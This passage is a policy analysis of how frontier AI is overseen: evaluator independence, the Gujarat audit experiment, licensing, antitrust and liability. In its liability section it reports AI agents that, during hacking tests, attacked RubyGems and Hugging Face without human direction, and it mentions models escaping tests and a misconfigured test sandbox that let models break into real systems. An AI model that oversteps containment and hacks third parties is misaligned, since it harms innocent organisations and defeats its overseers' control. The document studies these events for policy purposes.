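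METR chose its own conclusions and published several that must have been unwelcome to OpenAI, so one LessWrong reader went too far in arguing that its work "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". The reader's call for something like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, was more reasonable. The board lets aircraft makers help gather facts, because they know their machines best, but keeps them out of its analysis. It can subpoena evidence and doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate.

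In October, METR got Anthropic to agree to tighter limits on redactions, but METR's embedded team still depends on Anthropic's goodwill and so has some of the same reasons to be tactful.

### Firms that the labs pay

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic pays Accenture, although it prefers pooled or government funding. By Anthropic's criteria, evaluators also shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it operationally.

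Accenture's evaluation fee may be a smaller conflict of interest than its other business with Anthropic. The firm takes in about $70 billion a year, so losing one evaluation contract would do it little harm. But in December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic set up a joint business group to help large companies use Claude, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on it. If Accenture's evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe, they would make it harder for their colleagues to sell services built on it.

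Financial auditing has had the same problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Congress then stopped audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Strictly separating Accenture's evaluators from its salespeople would help. Banning firms from both evaluating and selling would help more, but it would rule out many of the big firms with enough staff to do the evaluations.

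Smaller evaluators have their own rules on conflicts of interest. Apollo Research's *Our norms* says that Apollo generally asks for a fair market fee and refuses any payment that depends on the result. Apollo also turns down grants and investments from companies it evaluates, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluations.

These are sensible rules, and other paid evaluators could copy them. But an unhappy lab can still pay this year's fee and give next year's contract to a less strict firm, and every evaluator knows this without being told.

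Irregular, a security company that tests models' hacking abilities for the labs, had a different kind of failure in 2026. These tests have to be sealed off so that the model attacks only practice targets, but Irregular misconfigured some of them, which led to intrusions into real organisations' systems.

This was a failure of competence, and changing who paid Irregular wouldn't have prevented it. Even an evaluator with no ties to any lab can create the danger it is supposed to measure, so a law that requires outside testing should also set standards for how testers contain the models. Who pays matters more after such a mistake, because the testing firm and its client would both rather describe it as minor.

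### The federal testing centre

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, needs the approval of the President's staff. It also needs the labs' cooperation, because no law requires them to supply their models, but it doesn't rely on them for money or future contracts.

Congress gives the federal AI testing centre $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. METR raised seven times the US centre's annual budget in six months. The computing credits that three people used in six days at OpenAI would have taken up 4 percent of that budget. With so little funding, the centre depends on the labs for help even if it accepts no money from them.

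AP compares the centre with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. That agency buys its test cars from ordinary dealers, so a manufacturer can't send it a specially strengthened one. CAISI can't buy a model that isn't on sale yet, so it has to ask the developer for access.

#### Two directors gone

The centre lost two directors in 2026. The White House asked the first, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his starting in April. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent agency, has been acting director.

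The first director's background could reasonably have worried people, because he would have been testing models from his former employer and its competitors. But the government knew where he had worked when it hired him. If the feud was the real reason, officials removed him for his ties to a company the President disliked, and the next director would have learned to be careful about which labs to praise.

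#### The end of public reports

In June, the week after Trump signed his order on frontier models, Hindustan Times reported that officials including Sean Cairncross had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. White House officials had already made the centre take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and xAI. The centre continued to test models internally.

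There are decent reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed report on how well a model breaks into power stations could help someone choose a model for that purpose. But officials could have published a summary, or just confirmed that a test had taken place. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. In November, AP still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

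OpenAI wanted the centre to have more money and support, and it had talked to officials about preserving the centre's powers. This counts slightly against the view that the labs are trying to escape scrutiny. But a lab could also support the centre because it would rather deal with a small technical body without legal authority than with the security agencies, which might delay its models.

#### Closer to the President

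In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing the news site The Information. They would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff from reprisals.

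The case for the move is better than it may look. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions. The centre's tests seem to have had little influence when the government restricted Anthropic's models in the summer. If its staff could explain in the right meeting what a model can do, the next decision might depend more on evidence. Supporters of the move also told AP that closeness to Trump could give the centre prominence and perhaps more funding.

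Critics told AP that officials might change or bury findings to please the technology industry. They could also exaggerate a danger to punish a company. Both worries are realistic, because the President has called AI catastrophe a hoax and boasted of his power over Amodei. According to América TeVé's Spanish version of the AP story, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice thinks the administration is presenting model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection and civil rights.

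Britain's institute also belongs to a government department and answers to ministers, but it regularly publishes its findings, so an evaluator can be close to political leaders and still report publicly. The centre could gain influence at the White House and also resume its reports. If Congress required it by law to publish, an adviser could no longer end that duty with an instruction.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights non-profit, raised a more basic objection in the same story. He asked what government testing is for if the government encourages labs to build their own evaluation systems and hire outside firms. One good answer would be to check the other evaluators' work, and there is unusually strong evidence that this helps.

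### The experiment in Gujarat

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested what happens when a company no longer chooses its own auditor. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire outside auditors every year to measure their emissions. Auditors needed the regulator's approval to practise, but each factory chose and paid its own.

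The economists studied 473 factories for two years and published the results in 2013. About half the factories, chosen at random, continued as before. For the others they changed several things at once:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool.
3. They sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit.
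4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit on smoke particles. When engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 59 percent did. An improbable number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within pollution limits. Audit firms that worked in both groups were more truthful when the factory wasn't their customer, so the improvement didn't come only from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. The factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the dirtiest ones cut the most.

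#### How much applies to AI

The Gujarat experiment shows that a whole profession can drift into telling customers what they want to hear, even when the auditors have official approval. That lesson applies most clearly to firms such as Accenture and Irregular. Their staff may be much more honest than Gujarat's auditors were, and they have well-known names to protect, but a well-known name did not prevent Arthur Andersen's audit failures.

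It applies less directly to METR, which has no fee to lose but could lose its access. METR's footnote about OpenAI suggests that this risk can influence an evaluator in a similar way. A legal right to enter the lab would solve that problem, but a common pool of money wouldn't.

Measurement is the biggest difference between AI evaluation and emissions testing. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions with a probe, and a second engineer can check the result the next day. Some AI tests can be checked this way, such as counting how many security holes a model finds, but others can't. Sayash Kapoor gave AP the example of an agent that books the correct flight but makes an enormous error along the way. An evaluator who looks only at the final result will miss the error. Two honest evaluators could also read the same transcript and disagree about whether the agent was deceiving anyone.

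Random assignment also needs a large enough pool of auditors, and only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model well. If they rotated among the labs, each would learn several competitors' secrets. Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models even from METR for this reason.

The economists changed four things together, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The repeat measurements may have contributed a lot. If so, a government might get much of the same benefit for AI by having a second team repeat a sample of tests, without first replacing every evaluator. The factories also faced a regulator that could shut them down. Truthful reports about AI labs would have less effect if nobody had the power to act on them.

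### What licences can and cannot repair

Legislators have tended to focus on who is qualified to audit. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and a state agency to write binding rules protecting auditors' integrity and independence. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license the assessors of the biggest labs.

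Such vetting would fix some of the weaknesses described above. A licensing agency could refuse an evaluator whose staff owned shares in a lab, require firms to choose between evaluating Claude and selling it, and make testers prove they can contain a model before they run it. It could also revoke a licence after a serious mistake.

But under both bills, the lab would choose its evaluator from those approved and pay that evaluator. Gujarat's auditors were officially approved too, and they still didn't report most of the violations.

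Congress could copy the experiment more closely. It could charge each large lab a fee, have the Commerce Department assign licensed evaluators at random, and pay a second team to repeat some of their work. Because there are so few evaluators, the lottery would start modestly, with three or four. The law would need strict penalties for leaking one lab's secrets to another. With a guaranteed right of access, evaluators would not have to worry about whether a lab would invite them back.

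That would leave the problem of the officials who run the scheme. They can refuse a licence to a critic or favour a friend, and this White House pushed out the head of its testing centre within days of his arrival. Fixed terms for the licensing officials and a right to appeal to a court would make that harder. Neither is much use unless evaluators can also publish, because a court can't easily correct a decision that nobody outside the government knows about.

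## Whether existing law is enough

Trump and Sacks both say existing law can already keep the labs in check. If they are right, Congress would have little need to license evaluators. Trump cites the government's criminal and regulatory powers, while Sacks cites product liability and says labs that want to slow down can do so without any change to antitrust law.

### Why rivals may not simply agree to slow down

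Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They use two tests, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in *AI Pacing Agreements*. Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal "per se", which means courts won't consider justifications for them. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

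If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to wait six months before training new models, a court could treat the agreement as a limit on output. Holland & Knight doubts that any safety argument would make it lawful under the first test. The labs would face much less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own training schedule.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument in 1978. A society of professional engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court answered that companies cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that an industry that believes this should ask Congress for an exemption. Amodei's case for pacing is close to the engineers', but he asked the government first.

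A lab that slows down alone does not violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, which requires an agreement between at least two parties. Anthropic could delay its next model by six weeks, and OpenAI could read about the delay and copy it, as long as each decided independently. Embedded evaluators don't require coordination between labs either, but they could create an antitrust problem later if they told one lab whether another was keeping to an agreed speed, as they would in Amodei's second step.

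### Four lawful routes

The labs can cooperate in several ways that carry less legal risk, and Miller argues that these leave more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. These options differ most in how well they protect the labs from private lawsuits.

| Route | Who has to act | What the labs get | Can customers still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department | A statement of whether it currently intends to challenge the plan | Yes |
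| Standards body | The labs and an organisation that sets technical standards | The rule of reason and lower damages, but only for the organisation itself | Yes |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | The President and the Attorney General | A legal defence for actions within the agreement | Yes, but the labs could use that defence |
| Exemption by statute | Congress | Whatever Congress writes | Only as far as Congress allows |

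To get a business review letter, the labs would describe their plan to the Justice Department before carrying it out. The department and the FTC have also given general guidance, announcing in 2014 that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks, such as the traces an intruder leaves behind. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers this a useful model for how labs could warn one another about dangerous behaviour by AI agents, but says it doesn't settle whether labs may coordinate release dates or the pace of research.

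Companies can abuse a standards body to shut out competitors. In the early 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited new members to pack a meeting of the association that publishes the National Electrical Code, and those members voted to keep plastic pipe out of the code. A plastic pipe maker sued, and the Supreme Court refused to shield one of the steel pipe makers from antitrust law. If the accord's signatories wrote a safety standard that only closed models could meet, an open-weight developer might bring a similar case.

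The Defense Production Act lets the President sponsor agreements among competitors for national defence. The Attorney General must first find, after consulting the FTC's chairman, that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the same purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to help companies coordinate supplies of masks and other medical goods. Presidents have generally used the power to increase supply, so an agreement to limit production would be unusual. The President would also have to sign the agreement, and he has called the danger a hoax.

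Congress could give the labs the firmest protection from antitrust liability, and a 2015 law already gives similar protection to companies that share information about cyber threats. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have extended that law through fiscal 2035, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). But agreeing with a rival not to train a model is very different from warning it about an attack.

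### What the enforcers have said

Ferguson explained his suspicion of the labs' request on 15 September, saying the companies wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

Two days later Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, took a friendlier position, saying the administration was considering updating the 2014 guidance to cover AI. He added that any frontier lab could have a meeting if it wanted one, but that none had asked, Perfil reports in *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about what Koenig calls a broad exemption, although Amodei had described a narrow one.

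Former Democratic officials also see no need for an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under Biden, said the law already allows genuine cooperation on safety. OpenAI seems to agree. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks without a waiver. Altman wrote that the labs could begin without waiting for an exemption or a law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

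Much of this apparent agreement depends on what people mean by safety cooperation. Labs can probably already share findings lawfully on how agents escape from tests, but none of these officials has said that the leading labs may promise one another to slow down. Sacks is therefore right about most safety work and about any lab acting alone, but a binding agreement to slow down would carry serious legal risk without help from the President or Congress.

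### The subscribers' lawsuit

The four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company in federal court in northern California on 18 September. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they allege the companies reached an agreement largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported it. They also cite the July letter on pacing as evidence.

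The subscribers argue that rivals cannot "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", in words quoted by CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not object to a lab choosing on its own to slow down.

The subscribers will have trouble proving that an agreement exists. Musk's "Dario is right" did not commit him to any particular delay, and the labs continued to release models during the autumn. The July letter is even weaker evidence, because antitrust law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a policy. The subscribers would also have to show what they lost, which would mean estimating the dollar value of any improvements Claude would have had without the alleged agreement.

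Even a weak case can make a company's lawyers cautious, since antitrust plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses. More than one such suit had been filed by late October, according to Crowell & Moring. As of early December, no court seems to have ruled on whether the labs broke the law.

### What the victim of an AI agent must prove

When an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the company first has to find out whose agent it was. In May 2026, somebody flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of malicious packages. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some of the packages had "oai" in their names, and OpenAI said it was investigating. Agents in another attack might not leave such a clue.

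The victim could then sue for negligence. It would have to prove four things, which Keith (2026) lists in *Panel*, a report of a discussion at the Congressional Internet Caucus:

1. The developer owed it a duty of care.
2. The developer failed to take reasonable precautions.
3. The victim suffered an injury that the law recognises.
4. The failure caused the injury.

Hugging Face could prove causation fairly easily, because OpenAI has admitted that its agents were responsible. Proving that OpenAI was careless would be harder. There is no settled standard for confining an AI agent, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence about its precautions, though a court could order the company to hand it over. The type of harm might also be an obstacle. Courts in many states don't let people recover purely financial losses through an ordinary negligence claim, so a company that only spent money on investigators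 and repairs could lose even if OpenAI had been careless.

Product liability can be easier for victims, who may win by showing that a product was defective without having to prove that its maker was careless. But courts have not settled whether AI software is a product. Hugging Face would have a further problem, since most of the agents that attacked it ran on an internal model that OpenAI had never sold. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, also lets victims sue. However, it was written to target people who break into computers on purpose, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anyone.

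Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, told the panel that lawyers would be "coming for your company", whatever the model did. He is right that companies can't escape liability by blaming their software, but a company can still win if the victim can't prove that the company was at fault.

### When the damage is more than the company is worth

The best argument for liability is that nobody has to predict which model will be dangerous. A lab pays about as much as the damage it causes, whether that is $10 million or $10 billion. The lab knows its models best and can choose the cheapest way to make them safe, without an official holding up a release. American courts can cost a frontier lab serious money. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors.

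This works only while the company can pay. Anthropic's valuation had passed $900 billion by June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. The US Transportation Department values preventing one death at more than $13 million when it decides whether a safety rule is worth its cost. By that measure, a pandemic that killed a million Americans would do $13 trillion of harm, about 14 times the company's value. The real payment would be far smaller, because the shares would collapse as soon as people learned who was responsible.

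The gap weakens a lab's incentive to prevent an accident. Suppose a lab could spend $5 billion to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of that pandemic. The expected harm is $13 billion, so the public would want the lab to spend the money. But the shareholders can lose at most the $900 billion their company is worth, so their expected loss is only $0.9 billion, and they would refuse if they thought only about money. Human extinction would lead to no liability at all, because nobody would be left to sue.

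Executives may have better reasons than money to avoid killing a million people. Liability also works well against the most likely accidents, and a lab that contains its agents to avoid a $50 million lawsuit may unintentionally prevent something worse. Sacks's argument is therefore good for most hacking incidents, perhaps including a repeat of the Hugging Face incident, but it is weakest for the catastrophes that the labs have warned about.

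Compulsory insurance could close part of the gap. The panel in Washington discussed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which American nuclear plants buy private insurance and promise to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together, the insurance and the fund provide roughly $16 billion. An insurer would want to inspect a lab before covering it, so insurance would also bring some outside review. But Congress also limited the nuclear companies' liability to about that amount, and even $16 billion would cover little of the damage from the giant botnet attack that Amodei fears.

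### The bills on liability

Senator Hawley has tried twice to make AI companies easier to sue. In 2025 he and Dick Durbin proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Victims could sue over a bad design or a missing warning.

Hawley announced the AI Agent Accountability Act with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, on 1 October 2026. The bill would extend the federal hacking law in two ways, as MeriTalk explains in *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Anyone who knowingly runs an agent would be liable if it recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

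OpenAI would struggle to deny knowing that its agents could hack, because it was testing their hacking skills when they attacked Hugging Face. The main question at trial would be whether its safeguards were reasonable. Published safety frameworks and outside audits would help a court decide by showing what other labs do, so Hawley's lawsuits may need some of the regulation he distrusts in order to succeed.

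The federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to block a company that was attempting a hacking offence. In principle, this could prevent damage, but only if officials heard about the attempt in time.

RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) objects to the bill, comparing it to making a car manufacturer pay for a robbery because the robbers drove away in its car. It also warns that heavy penalties would slow American companies in the race with China. The comparison is reasonable when a criminal misuses a model, but it doesn't fit the Hugging Face case, where the model acted on its own with no criminal directing it.

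Lori Trahan released a draft of her own liability bill, the CLAIM Act, on 7 October. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Such victims, like Hugging Face, often have no contract with the developer. At least one large AI provider's terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright, but a third party whose computers the agent attacks has never agreed to those terms.

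Neither bill had become law by early December. Trahan wants both audits and lawsuits, so her draft weakens the suggestion that legislators must choose between them.

### The FTC's investigation

The FTC opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas a court can enforce.

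Each FTC demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The commission also plans to question senior executives under oath and to send demands to other organisations. The FTC can compel testimony only for its own investigations, and Congress issues its own subpoenas, so CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* is wrong to say the commission could make the companies testify before Congress.

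The FTC's authority comes from a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. False claims about safety would be deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Because likely injury is enough, the commission can act before anyone is hurt. It has used this law against companies that failed to protect customers' data properly.

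Ferguson may not want to go that far. In August he said his commission had stopped pursuing AI tools merely because someone could use them illegally and was focusing on false claims, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). But in September, after the Hugging Face attack, he suggested that developers should be liable when an agent they have instructed in a cybersecurity test hacks somebody.

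The Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It can get an order that changes how the company behaves, then seek fines if the company breaks it. Some of these orders have been severe. In 2021 the commission made a photo app delete the facial recognition models it had built with customers' pictures. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, but as with the photo app, the order came after the harm.

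### Can an agency hold a model back?

No federal agency has a general power to block a frontier model before its release. A few can block particular uses. For example, the Food and Drug Administration can block software that diagnoses disease. The closest thing to a general power is the one the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026.

A US company had told officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's models and access their full hacking abilities. On 12 June Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to Mythos or Fable. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos again, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends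 Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. By 1 July he had lifted the controls without explaining them, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

The government can take a model away from the public within hours, but the legal basis for using export controls to do it is shaky. Lutnick relied on a law about new technologies essential to national security and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. The Commerce Department had advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely over the internet was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Because Lutnick lifted the controls so soon, a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

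Anthropic called the order disproportionate and said that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new models. Anthropic had reason to object to an order against itself, but American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also treats the episode as a sign of how uncertain things are without a clear statute.

Export controls also miss some of the dangers the labs describe. Lutnick used them to recall Fable after it was already on sale. They would not apply to a lab whose American employees trained a dangerous model for internal use, because the lab would not be exporting anything. Only bills such as the FRONTIER Act would create the power to halt that kind of work.

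### Paying afterwards or checking first

American drug law once relied heavily on punishing sellers after they had caused harm. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. No law had required the company to test the medicine for safety. Officials could seize the bottles only because the label said "elixir", a term for medicines containing alcohol, and this one had none. The company paid a fine of about $26,000. The next year Congress required drug makers to show that a new medicine was safe before selling it.

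The FTC is in a somewhat similar position today, since its clearest power over a dangerous model is to challenge what the developer claims about it. But requiring review before release can also do harm. Patients have died waiting for good medicines that officials were slow to approve. Without a reliable test of whether an AI model will escape its developer's control, a reviewer could delay a harmless model for months and still approve a dangerous one.

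Sacks's worry that an approval process would replace liability has some basis in other industries. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal approval of a medical device blocks many claims by injured patients, but in 2009 it let a woman who had lost an arm sue the maker of an approved drug. The rulings differed mostly because Congress had written the two laws differently. If Congress requires audits of frontier models, it can specify that a lab that passes one can still be sued.
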